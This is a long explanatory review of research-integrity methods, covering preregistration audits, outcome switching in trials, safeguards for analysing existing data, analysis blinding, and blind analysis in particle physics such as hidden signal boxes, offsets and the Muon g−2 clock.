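*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) seemed to offer more direct evidence for preregistration, but *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it in September 2024. In this large project, the researchers studied 16 new effects and reported that they replicated at a high rate, which they credited to large samples, preregistration and openness about methods. The paper's 17 authors included Nosek and Ebersole, who had co-written *The Preregistration Revolution*, and Nelson, one of the three researchers who ran the Beatles experiment.

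Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), whose criticism prompted the investigation, compared the paper with the project's own records in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They found that the team had originally planned to investigate whether effects decline merely because scientists study them, not to measure replicability. The team had also not preregistered the analyses of replicability, despite stating in the paper that it had.

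The missing plan mattered because replicability has several reasonable definitions. *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a blog post about the critique, describes how the team's measure differed from earlier ones. The team counted a replication as successful if the result was significant in the predicted direction, even if it disagreed with the team's own confirmation study. The team also included laboratories' replications of their own findings, and pooled repeated tests of one effect with tests of different effects.

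The journal's *Retraction Note* (2024) cited misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) how she reviewed the paper for the journal during its investigation, which lasted more than seven months. She looked for the preregistrations that the paper said existed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. Reviewers of the original submissions had already complained about the lack of detail on the pilots.

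The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence for preregistration, but it does not mean that the 16 effects are false or that preregistration makes findings less reliable. Even without the false claim, the design could not have shown that preregistration caused the high rate, because the project's laboratories adopted all the practices together.

The researchers were among the best-informed people in the world on this subject, yet the journal's reviewers accepted their claim of preregistration. Outsiders could disprove it because the team had put its records in a public archive. Nobody was required to check the claim against those records before publication, whereas in a registered report that kind of check is the main task of the second-stage reviewers.

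## Plans compared with papers: how often researchers keep to what they registered

Most evidence on whether researchers keep to their registered plans comes from audits of published papers, because outside registered reports, usually nobody is required to check before publication.

An auditor compares the paper with the last version of the plan from before the study began, checking details such as the main outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. The auditor also records whether the paper discloses each difference. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented diabetes trial. The team registers the average change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as its main outcome. Its paper instead reports the share of patients whose HbA1c was below 7%, and doesn't disclose that this differs from the registered outcome. This is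 *outcome switching*, and it matters because the team could have tried several cut-offs before settling on 7%. The team also enrolled 212 patients instead of the planned 300, a deviation that the paper discloses and attributes to slow recruitment.

### Outcomes in medical trials

An early audit, *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), used protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in the 1990s. Public registries later made such comparisons easier. One audit that used them covered 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from leading journals, indexed in 2008. Investigators had registered 147 of these trials before they ended and with a clear main outcome. In 46 of the 147 (31%), the published main outcome differed from the registered one. The auditors could work out the effect of the change in only 23 of these 46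 trials, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five major medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and wrote to the journal to try to correct the record whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy. They counted declared changes as correct reporting because their standard, the CONSORT reporting guidelines, lets researchers change outcomes after a trial starts if the paper declares and explains the change.

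| Journal | Trials | With a public pre-trial protocol | Planned main outcomes reported as main outcomes | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
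| Total | 67 | 29 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

The papers reported secondary outcomes less reliably than main ones. They gave results for only 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. The two journals that rejected every letter had the best records on main outcomes, although the *New England Journal* papers left out more than half of their planned secondary outcomes. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter.

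### How editors and researchers replied

Some of the replies were wrong. Editors at the *New England Journal* told journalists that COMPare had overlooked a hepatitis C result for week four, but the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. Editors there and at *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, but the papers they published included unplanned ones.

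The dispute over which document counts as the plan is more serious. Editors at *Annals* wrote that they rely on the protocol because registry entries are often vague or out of date. COMPare also preferred protocols, but fewer than half the trials had a public pre-trial protocol, so it generally had to use the registry for the rest. The table gives the editors some support, since main outcomes matched best at the journals where most protocols were public. Some mismatches elsewhere may come from poor registry entries. But if a private protocol and a public entry name different outcomes at the same date, readers can't tell which was the plan, and a team could later cite whichever suits its results.

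Twenty research teams replied to the 23 published letters, and Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies in a companion paper. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, said it had signed a detailed analysis plan before unblinding. This is a real safeguard, because people who don't know which patients received which drug cannot pick the outcome that favours one drug. But CONSORT still requires authors to declare any change made after the trial starts. Goldacre and colleagues also found that PATHWAY-2's registry entries from February and July 2015 listed different outcomes, and that neither list matched the June protocol.

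Another team had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years. COMPare treated each time point as a separate outcome, which produced 21 of the 25 undeclared additions it counted at the *BMJ*. The team objected that this exaggerated the problem. Counting time points separately makes sense because a treatment may seem to work at six months but not at twelve. But this team had reported every time point, so it had not hidden the unfavourable ones.

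Some undeclared changes were improvements. One team had planned to compare how long patients stayed in hospital, but patients who die early have short stays, which could make a dangerous treatment look efficient. The team therefore reported survivors' stays and days to death separately. A sentence in the paper explaining the change would have met CONSORT's requirements.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote the letters and also judged the replies, some of which they labelled "rhetoric", so a neutral reader might have judged the replies more generously. Their coding of the trials is easier to trust because they published every data sheet, and feedback exposed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

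#### A larger check of registry entries

In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each trial's registry entry at the start of the trial with its final entry. Of 27,227 drug trials that began between 2008 and 2022, 40.7% had added, removed or substantially modified a main outcome. The share was 47.7% among industry-funded trials and 32.9% among the rest, and it fell over time.

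These figures do not measure outcome switching, because Bulovic and colleagues did not look at the papers, and the papers may have disclosed the changes. Modifications were by far the most common change, and the model detected them least reliably. In a test on 100 hand-labelled trials, it scored 0.67 for modifications, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

### Deviations in psychology

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They found 38 plans for the 23 articles, but set aside four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because basic details such as the sample size or statistical analysis were missing. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans on all six items checked, and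 one disclosed every deviation. Each of the other 24 had at least one deviation that its authors had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12).

Claesen and colleagues showed their coding to the studies' authors and changed 14 of 162 judgements as a result. Eight disagreements remained. Six were about sample size, and in most of these the authors considered a difference of a few participants too small to count. Other authors had not mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses, which can mean that someone took part twice, because they considered removing them standard practice. The count of 24 therefore includes some trivial deviations.

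*The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, also found frequent undisclosed deviations among 300 psychology studies. It found no improvement over time, but a smaller audit of gambling research, cited by Claesen and colleagues, found that adherence improved between 2017 and 2020. The 193 preregistered studies that reported positive results as often as ordinary papers were a subset of these 300, according to *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a conference summary by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues. This overlap makes departures from plans a more likely reason why preregistered studies reported positive results as often as ordinary papers.

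Newer audits of other fields are similar:

- In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only four papers, 28% of the sample, had kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation.
- More than two-thirds of the preregistered sports science articles in *The Uptake of Preregistration* contained hypotheses that were not in the plan.
- *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses* covers 35 preregistered reviews. In 12 of them the outcomes of interest differed between plan and article, and authors disclosed only 17% of their deviations on outcomes.

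These audits show that researchers do not reliably follow the plans they register. It is much harder to determine whether the deviations made the results worse. Someone would have to run the planned analysis and compare it with the published one, as Turner and colleagues could do with the FDA's files on antidepressants.

The psychology audits offer only indirect evidence on this point. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, an earlier audit of 459 preregistrations, found that 52% of studies omitted a registered hypothesis and 57% added one. If authors were mainly trying to get significant results, the added hypotheses should have been significant more often than the others, but the auditors did not find sufficient evidence of that. In the cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials, most of the changes that auditors could assess favoured significant results. That evidence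 is stronger, but it comes from only 23 trials.

### Vague plans

Auditors can only find a deviation if the plan is specific enough. Suppose a team wants to test whether an eight-week walking programme makes people happier, and writes only "we will examine well-being" in its plan. Auditors could not tell whether the team later switched from one measure of well-being to another.

| Decision | Options under the vague plan | A precise plan |
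|---|---|---|
| Measure | A life-satisfaction questionnaire or daily mood ratings | Total score on the life-satisfaction questionnaire |
| Time | At the end of the programme or three months later | At the end of the programme |
| People | Everyone assigned to the programme, or only those who attended at least half the walks | Everyone assigned to the programme |
| Adjustment | With or without adjusting for well-being at the start | Adjusted for the questionnaire score at the start |

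Four decisions with two options each allow 16 analyses. If the programme had no effect, 16 independent analyses would give at least one significant result 56% of the time, though the figure would be lower here because these analyses overlap. The precise plan settles all four decisions. If it also fixes the sample size, the statistical test, the significance threshold and the treatment of outliers and unanswered questions, it allows only one analysis.

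All 16 analyses are consistent with "we will examine well-being", so an auditor would find no deviation whichever one the team published. A team that registered the precise plan and published the three-month result would have deviated. Vague plans can therefore make researchers look more faithful to their plans than they are. Claesen and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was unfair in this way because they gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt. In the gambling audit, coders could not determine adherence for about 41% of items because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, gave too little information.

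Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, measured how much plans leave open. They compared 52 plans written on a structured form, which had 26 questions and detailed instructions, with 53 written on a form that gave little guidance. They scored each plan on 29 researcher degrees of freedom, from 0 for a choice left fully open to 3 for a choice the plan settled while explicitly ruling out alternatives. The median score was 0.81 for the structured form and 0.57 for the less structured one.

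| Plans that did not address | Structured form | Free form |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 58% | 85% |
| Missing data | 29% | 81% |
| The criteria for drawing conclusions, such as the significance threshold | 2% | 85% |

The scale is harsh. Every plan scored zero on three of the 29 items, because those items required an explicit promise, such as not to add another main outcome. Researchers chose their own form, and the structured one was for a competition with $1,000 prizes, in which staff checked that entrants had answered every question. These differences may have affected the scores, but the structured form's questions probably helped too, since the plans that used it tended to do best on the choices those questions covered.

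Bakker and colleagues also had two people count the hypotheses in each plan, and their counts matched for only 14% of plans. This casts some doubt on audits of added and omitted hypotheses, because some of the apparent changes may only be differences in how readers interpreted the plans.

### Disclosing a deviation

Researchers can disclose a deviation briefly. One team, whose article won a badge, had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and said so in a sentence. Another team excluded eight participants under a registered rule and four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. It reported both numbers and added that keeping the four would not have changed any result. This detail is especially useful because it tells readers whether the deviation mattered.

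When there are several changes, a table is clearer. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* has one that lists, among other things, a participant excluded for having taken part in an earlier experiment, and follow-up analyses dropped because the main effects were not significant. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a survey experiment on AI in facial surgery, commits to a fuller table that will give, for each deviation, the registered decision, the change, the reason, and the result of the analysis as originally planned. Claesen and colleagues recommend putting such disclosures in the main text or linking to them directly, because few readers will compare the paper with the plan themselves.

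### Recomputing the results of registered reports

Even a paper that follows its plan can contain calculation errors. In *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology*, Obels, Lakens and colleagues (2020) tested whether they could reproduce the published numbers by running each paper's original code on its original data. Unlike a replication, this requires no new experiment.

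Obels and colleagues examined 62 registered reports published between 2014 and 2018, 36 of which had shared both data and code. They got the code to run for 31 and reproduced the main results of 21, which is 58% of the 36 and about a third of all 62. The usual obstacles were missing pieces of code and code that produced errors. They did not ask the original researchers for help, so a failure means only that an outsider could not confirm the published result from the shared files. Ordinary papers can be even harder to check. At the journal *Cognition*, only 10% of articles came with analysis code even after the journal made data sharing mandatory.

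### Checking plans before publication

Reviewers could catch many undisclosed deviations, but few check the registration. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles from the PLOS journals, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration in their reports. In a 2013 survey that Cummins and colleagues cite, about a third of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Checking is slow, and COMPare's assessments took one to seven hours per trial.

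Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck to make comparing plans with papers faster. The software finds the passages in the plan and the paper that bear on each item being compared, and a language model then judges whether they agree. Users can click through to the original wording and overrule the model. Its developers say it has caught deviations they had missed, but they have not yet published accuracy figures. Measuring accuracy is difficult because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the developers plan to test whether RegCheck agrees with human auditors as often as the auditors agree with one another.

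## Preregistration when the analyst already knows the data

A paper can match its registered plan exactly and still mislead readers if the researchers knew the result when they wrote the plan, and the date on the plan doesn't show what they had already seen. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022) note in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* that investigators registered 45 of the 323 medical trials in the audit described above only after the trials were over.

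This problem is hard to avoid in much research. Epidemiologists and social scientists often work with surveys, health records or long-running studies that other people collected, and many return to the same dataset throughout their careers. At worst, a researcher tries several analyses and registers the one that worked. But even an honest researcher may know enough about the data to guess the result of an analysis she hasn't run. Suppose she has already found that children in one study who slept badly at age seven were more anxious at ten, and she now registers a plan to test whether poor sleep also predicts depression at ten. She can guess the result because anxiety and depression tend to occur together.

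### Grades of prior knowledge

| Situation when the team registers | What the date on the plan shows | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has collected the data | The plan came before the result | Evidence of when data collection began |
| The data exist, but the team has not seen them | Nothing on its own | Proof that somebody else controlled access |
| The team has seen some of the data | Nothing on its own | A record of which variables or people the team had seen |
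| The team knows results from other people's papers | The plan came before this paper, but perhaps not before the answer | A list of those results, and ideally new data |

These grades do not form a strict ranking. Someone who has opened a dataset only to check participants' ages may know less about the answer than someone who has never opened it but has read ten papers based on it.

Some publishers of registered reports now formally grade how much researchers already know about their data. Peer Community In (2020), an organisation that reviews study plans independently of journals, places each plan on a scale of "levels of bias". A team that starts collecting data before its plan is accepted drops to a lower level, but the study still counts as a registered report. Journals that rely on these reviews can require a minimum level, according to PCI Registered Reports' *List of PCI RR-friendly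 journals*. TEBT's *Preregistration categories* sets out a similar policy, in which authors propose a level and the editor decides. But in May 2023, only 57% of journals offering registered reports would accept one based on existing data, according to a case study from the University of York (2023).

### Evidence that nobody has looked

Researchers cannot analyse official statistics before an agency releases them, so registering a plan before the release is a simple safeguard. The economist David Neumark has used this approach to study minimum wages, a subject on which economists have long disagreed. In *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*, Neumark and Yen followed a plan they had registered before the release of data covering two years of increases. They found "a hint" of job losses in Californian cities. Nationally, they found some evidence of losses among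 teenagers, but not among young adults or people who had left high school without a diploma. If a team had chosen which groups to study after seeing these results, it could have reported only the losses among teenagers.

The design needs no cooperation from anyone, and a sceptic can check the data's release date. Researchers can also repeat it as more data arrive. *Minimum Wage Analysis Using a Pre-Committed Research Design*, for example, has one version with evidence through 2017 and another with evidence through 2018. However, researchers still know the earlier results. An economist who knows that one method has usually shown job losses, and another has not, can register the one that gives the result she prefers. The new data then show whether the old pattern continues, but not whether the method was right. The design also cannot help with a question that only old data can answer.

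When data already exist, evidence that researchers preregistered before getting access has to come from whoever holds the data. Scott and Kline (2019), in *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout*, propose logging when researchers obtain data, as a library logs loans, so that authors can show they registered first. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that the log should also record which variables each person received, and that a plan should link to every co-author's access history. The Twins Early Development Study, a British cohort, requires researchers to preregister before it gives them access.

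Access fees can keep researchers from requesting data in stages. The York researchers used ALSPAC, a long-running study of families in the Bristol area, which charges for access. They therefore had to request every variable at the start of their grant, before they had planned each project in detail. They then controlled their own access by extracting the variables in subsets. They may have done this scrupulously, but readers have to take their word for it. A custodian could solve this problem by releasing variables in stages for a single fee.

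Even a perfect log does not record conference talks, conversations with colleagues or papers the researchers have read, and it cannot cover a file that anyone can download anonymously.

### Splitting the sample

Researchers who want to explore a dataset and also test what they find can divide it at random. They explore one part, register a plan based on what they saw, and carry it out on the other part, the *holdout*. Baldwin and colleagues recommend that an independent data manager make the split, since a researcher who has both parts could look at the holdout before registering a plan. Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis*, propose a version called an Explore and Confirm Analysis Workflow, which they say gives protection that ordinary preregistration cannot.

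Testing on only half the sample makes the estimate less precise. When a study compares the averages of two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. Halving the sample replaces n with n/2, which raises the standard error to √(4/n). This is larger by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

The treatment in the earlier example raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations. The table shows what happens to a test at the 5% threshold for this treatment in a dataset with 400 people per group.

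| Share of data kept for the test | People per group | Standard error | Power | Average of significant positive estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.071 | 81% | 0.22 |
| 65% | 260 | 0.088 | 63% | 0.25 |
| Half | 200 | 0.100 | 52% | 0.28 |

With an even split, the study has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, and when it does, it overestimates the effect by about 40%. Baldwin and colleagues suggest using a smaller share of the data for exploration, such as 35%, which recovers some of the lost power. In a very large dataset, the loss of power hardly matters. With 4,000 people per group, either half would detect this effect almost every time.

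Splitting the data also cannot reveal a fault that affects the whole dataset. If a questionnaire measures well-being badly, it does so in both halves, and a spurious result caused by the poor measurement will pass the test. Baldwin and colleagues therefore recommend a further replication in an independent sample.

### A holdout that can be used more than once

A holdout is a clean test only once. If the hypothesis fails and the researcher revises it and tests it on the same holdout again, she has begun to fit it to that data too. This problem is familiar in machine learning, where developers often check many versions of a model against the same test data.

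In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show that a holdout set can make a useless rule look accurate if the analyst has already used it to choose variables. They generated 20,000 records, each containing 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst selected 500 variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined them into a rule for predicting the label. The rule appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, although no rule could truly do better than 50% because the labels were random.

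Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst explores the first half freely and submits a question with a numerical answer, such as the accuracy of a rule.
2. The program calculates the answer in both halves.
3. If the two answers are close, the program returns the one from the first half. The analyst could have calculated that herself, so she learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
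4. If the answers are far apart, the program returns the holdout's answer with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good rule. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few enough of them use up the budget. However, their simulations used looser settings than the proof requires.

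The method suits large datasets much better than typical psychology experiments. In the simulations, "close" meant within about 0.04. With 200 people in each half, two percentages near 50% would differ by more than that by chance about 42% of the time, so the analyst would soon use up the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no and allows a wider range of hypotheses. Both methods need a custodian to run the program, because an analyst with her own copy of the holdout can bypass it.

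### Hiding the outcome

A custodian can also give researchers the whole dataset except the outcome. Before registering a plan, the researchers can check for missing data, see which variables overlap and match similar people for comparison. Statisticians have recommended this for two decades in studies that compare treated and untreated people without random assignment.

Fisher (2020) shows in *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* that hiding the outcomes from the analyst offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose a researcher wants to show that an exercise programme lowers blood pressure. She has no blood pressure readings, but she knows that blood pressure rises with age and can see that people in the programme are slightly older than the others. Adjusting for age will therefore make the programme look better. If the people in the programme had been younger, she could have left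 age out. Either choice is defensible, and she can pick the favourable one without seeing any outcomes.

Fisher compares an analyst who has seen the outcomes and picks the most favourable analysis with a blinded analyst who uses the visible variables to try to do the same. Under certain conditions, the blinded analyst's average estimate is at least ρ times the other's, where ρ is the square root of the share of variation in the outcome that the visible variables explain. If they explain a quarter of it, ρ is 0.5, so for a useless treatment the blinded analyst could produce at least half as much false benefit on average as the analyst who saw the outcomes. This is a worst case, because Fisher's blinded analyst is trying to cheat and knows exactly how the variables relate to the outcome. But researchers who have worked on a subject for years may know those relationships fairly well.

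#### Shuffling the data

*Analysis blinding*, as social scientists practise it, keeps the outcome in the dataset but disguises it. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) describe the steps in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*. A data manager receives the real data and shuffles the outcome, so that one participant's score ends up beside another participant's answers. An analyst uses the shuffled data to settle every step of the analysis, from exclusions to the final test. The analyst then registers the procedure, receives the real data and runs the analysis.

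The data manager shuffles scores between people if different people took part under different conditions, and within each person if everyone took part under every condition. When the outcome consists of several questionnaire items, the manager keeps each participant's answers together so that the analyst can still check whether the items agree.

Shuffling preserves the overall distribution of the scores, unlike adding random noise. The analyst can see that a tenth of the scores are missing, or that most people chose the top of the scale, and plan accordingly. A manager can instead relabel the data, for example by calling the treated and untreated groups A and B. This hides which group did better, but not the size of the difference. Physicists have developed other ways of hiding an answer, and cosmologists use some of them even when results from earlier surveys are already published.

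Shuffling also has weaknesses. Shuffling every variable separately hides from the analyst whether two of them overlap and what predicts missing answers. If the manager shuffles only the outcome, the analyst can see both, but the groups' ages also stay visible, so the analyst can use Fisher's trick.

Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen developed their proposal after replicating three online experiments. The project team had asked the original authors to approve each plan, but the original authors raised many of their concerns about data quality and errors in the code only after seeing the results. Some of these concerns were reasonable, but by then both sides knew whether the replication had succeeded. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest sending the original authors the shuffled data and the finished code before the results. This would not have settled every dispute, because some original authors argued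 that the people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the project recruited participants, had changed too much since the first study for a fair comparison.

### An experiment with 120 teams

The best evidence on analysis blinding comes from an experiment that compared it with preregistration. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) had 120 teams analyse the same survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries to find out whether religious people report higher well-being, and whether this depends on how normal and desirable religion is in their country. Sixty-one teams preregistered an analysis without the data, and 59 developed one on a blinded version. All then received the real data.

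Teams that preregistered had an estimated 38% chance of departing from their plan, compared with 20% for teams that used blinding. The evidence that blinding led to fewer deviations was strong (a Bayes factor of 71.4). *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, the researchers' synopsis on Bayesian Spectacles, reports what the teams changed. Of the eleven teams that changed their rules for excluding participants, ten had preregistered. Of the nine that changed how they measured religiosity or another explanatory variable, eight had preregistered. Both decisions are hard to make well without seeing any data.

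The researchers had expected blinding to be faster, but found strong evidence that both methods took about the same time (Bayes factor of 13.2). They found no clear evidence that blinding felt like less effort, and only moderate evidence on frustration.

The experiment shows that blinding helps researchers write plans they can follow, but not that it makes results more accurate. The count of deviations relies on the teams' own reports, and the audits described earlier found that researchers often fail to disclose deviations. The teams also had little reason to p-hack, since they had no paper that depended on a positive result. They had little room to p-hack on the main question either, because all 99 teams whose results the organisers could put on a common scale found a positive relationship, and every interval excluded zero.

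The survey was new, so none of the teams knew the data beforehand. This is the most important difference from work with existing data. Shuffling cannot make analysts forget what they already know about a dataset, and no experiment has yet shown how well it restrains those who have worked with one for years.

The teams' answers also varied, even though each had planned its analysis in advance. Only eight of the 99 reported an estimate and interval that matched another team's. On the second question, 65% of the 101 comparable estimates had an interval that excluded zero. A team that already knew the data could have registered an analysis with either result.

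### What an informed analyst's plan is worth

Sceptics can argue that a plan written by someone who already has the data is unverifiable, and possibly worse than no plan. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that such a plan can make a claim seem more credible than it should. Readers cannot check whether a researcher looked at the data before writing the plan, and one who did has a strong incentive to deny it.

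The usual argument for preregistering anyway is that most researchers who know a dataset have not run every possible analysis of it, so a plan still fixes their remaining choices. The Center for Open Science's *Preregistering secondary data analyses* adds that planning forces researchers to think about whether their methods suit their theory, and that disclosing what they already know lets others judge the result. Baldwin and colleagues want plans to list all earlier access to the data and any papers the team has published or is preparing from the same data.

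Preregistering an analysis of data the researcher already knows can reduce false positives but still mislead readers about how likely they are. Suppose a researcher secretly tries five independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and registers the most promising one. Her chance of a false positive is 23%. Without a plan, she might have tried five more, raising it to 40%. The plan therefore helps, but a reader who doesn't know about the other analyses will assume the chance is 5%. If she had disclosed all five, the reader could have corrected for them.

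Disclosure works only for what researchers remember and are willing to admit. For researchers who know their data well, Baldwin and colleagues prefer a *multiverse analysis*, which runs every defensible analysis and reports all the results. One such study of digital technology and teenagers' well-being found that a small negative relationship shrank once the analysis included adequate control variables. This approach does not require ignorance of the data, but someone must still decide which analyses are defensible, and an informed researcher can leave out a control variable that would undermine the result. Preregistering the list of analyses would at least let a critic see the omission.

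## Blind analysis in particle physics: how the answer is hidden and when it is revealed

Particle physicists know the values that earlier teams published, so they hide their own result from themselves during the analysis. An analyst may know what theory predicts, but she cannot tell whether a correction would move her team's result closer to that prediction. What a team has to hide depends on the measurement. The result of a search for a rare decay may depend on two or three recorded events, while a precision measurement extracts one number from millions of events.

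### Hiding the events that matter

Nearly every event has something unusual about it if a physicist looks closely enough. A team searching for a very rare decay could therefore find a respectable reason to keep or drop any single event, and with so few events, that choice could decide the result. The *hidden signal box* takes the choice away:

1. The team simulates the decay to learn what it would look like in the detector, and draws a box around that region on a plot of two measured quantities, such as mass and momentum.
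2. Software removes the real events inside the box from every plot and data file.
3. The team sets its cuts and uses events just outside the box to estimate how many ordinary events, called background, should lie inside it.
4. The team opens the box and counts.

If the team expects 0.5 background events and finds three, the probability of getting three or more by chance alone is about 1.4%. That figure can be trusted only because nobody had seen those three events when choosing the cuts. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* lists such straightforward p-values as a main advantage of blind analysis.

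Klein and Roodman trace the method to E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that looked for kaons decaying into a muon and an electron. The hidden region, called the box, turned out to be empty, so the team reported an upper limit on how often the decay happens. Klein and Roodman advise making the box larger than the region a team expects to use, because the team can shrink it while still blind, but enlarging it would add events the team has already seen.

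The method works only if physicists know where to look and can estimate the background from outside the box. The search for the Higgs boson met the first condition because data collected up to the end of 2011 had already shown signs of a particle with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* describes how researchers hid that mass range in the new data, tested their model on the rest, and applied the same model when they opened the box.

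### Hiding the number

Dunnington kept an angle in his apparatus secret from himself. He wrote in 1932 that an experimenter can unconsciously "seek for those corrections and refinements which shift the results in the desired direction". A group at the University of California, Irvine, took a similar precaution in 1985 when it tested Newton's law of gravity to about one part in 10,000. The test depended on the pull of a 43-gram mass. The group knew the mass only to within 1%, and someone outside the group kept the exact figure.

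With most modern detectors, a team cannot hide the answer by leaving one part unmeasured, because it needs calibrations throughout the analysis. Instead, the software usually adds a secret constant, called a *hidden offset*, to the result before displaying it.

Suppose two teams analyse the same data to measure a quantity that theory puts between 5 and 20. Team A's real answer is 16.3 and team B's is 14.9, but neither team can see its own.

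| Stage | Team A sees | Team B sees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offsets (+41.2 for A, −27.5 for B) | 57.5 | −12.6 | 70.1, which means nothing |
| Common offset (+33.8 for both) | 50.1 | 48.7 | 1.4, the true difference |
| Common offset, after B corrects a mistake | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Offset removed | 16.3 | 16.2 | 0.1 |

While the teams have separate offsets, neither can drift towards the other's answer. Once they use the same offset, it cancels out of the difference between their answers. A gap of 1.4 is too large for two analyses of the same data, so both teams look for the cause, and B finds that it has applied one correction twice. B can see that fixing the mistake raises its answer by 1.3, but not whether this brings the answer closer to the theoretical prediction. The teams cannot find a mistake they share by comparing answers.

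KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, was the first to use a hidden offset. It measured ε′/ε, which describes a small difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of kaons. Two earlier experiments had disagreed by about 2.5 standard errors, and theoretical estimates ran from a few ten-thousandths to about 15 ten-thousandths. KTeV's fitting program displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × ε′/ε + C

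The program picked the sign at random and drew C from a bell curve with a width of about 60 ten-thousandths, far wider than the range of plausible answers. The random sign hid which way a correction moved the result. In the example above, with a sign of −1 and the common offset, the program would have displayed 17.5 and 18.9. The teams would still have seen a gap of 1.4, but not which team had the higher answer.

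KTeV ran two analyses in parallel, each with its own random choices. When both were complete, the teams switched to the same choices and compared their results while still blind. They learned the real value one week before announcing it, and Harrison's *Blind Analysis* reports that they changed nothing during that week.

An offset does not hide a result that physicists can read from a graph. BaBar, an experiment at Stanford, measured how differently B mesons and their antiparticles decay over time. The two decay curves lean in opposite directions, so a physicist could judge the difference by eye. BaBar therefore flipped one of the curves and shifted both by a secret amount. By its third published result, the team had found a simpler method and plotted the particles and antiparticles together, which hid the difference.

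### The muon's concealed clock

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and the strength of its magnetism depends slightly on every kind of particle that exists, including any not yet discovered. *Muon g−2* experiments measure this strength from the ratio of two frequencies. One is how fast the muons' spins turn relative to their direction of travel, and the other indicates the strength of the magnetic field. At Brookhaven, according to *Muon g-2*, no member of the collaboration could work on both frequencies, and the people working on each kept the offset added to their frequency secret from the others.

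Fermilab repeated the experiment with more muons and concealed the clock as well. The detectors time muon decays by counting ticks, nominally 40 million per second. Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* says that two of the laboratory's scientists from outside the collaboration set the clock to a different rate in March 2018. They kept it in a locked crate, and independent scientists checked it weekly, as *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) describes. The collaboration knew only that the rate lay within a range of 50 parts per million. This range was about twenty times the 2.4 parts per million gap between Brookhaven's result and the theory of the time, so the collaboration could not tell whether the new data supported Brookhaven.

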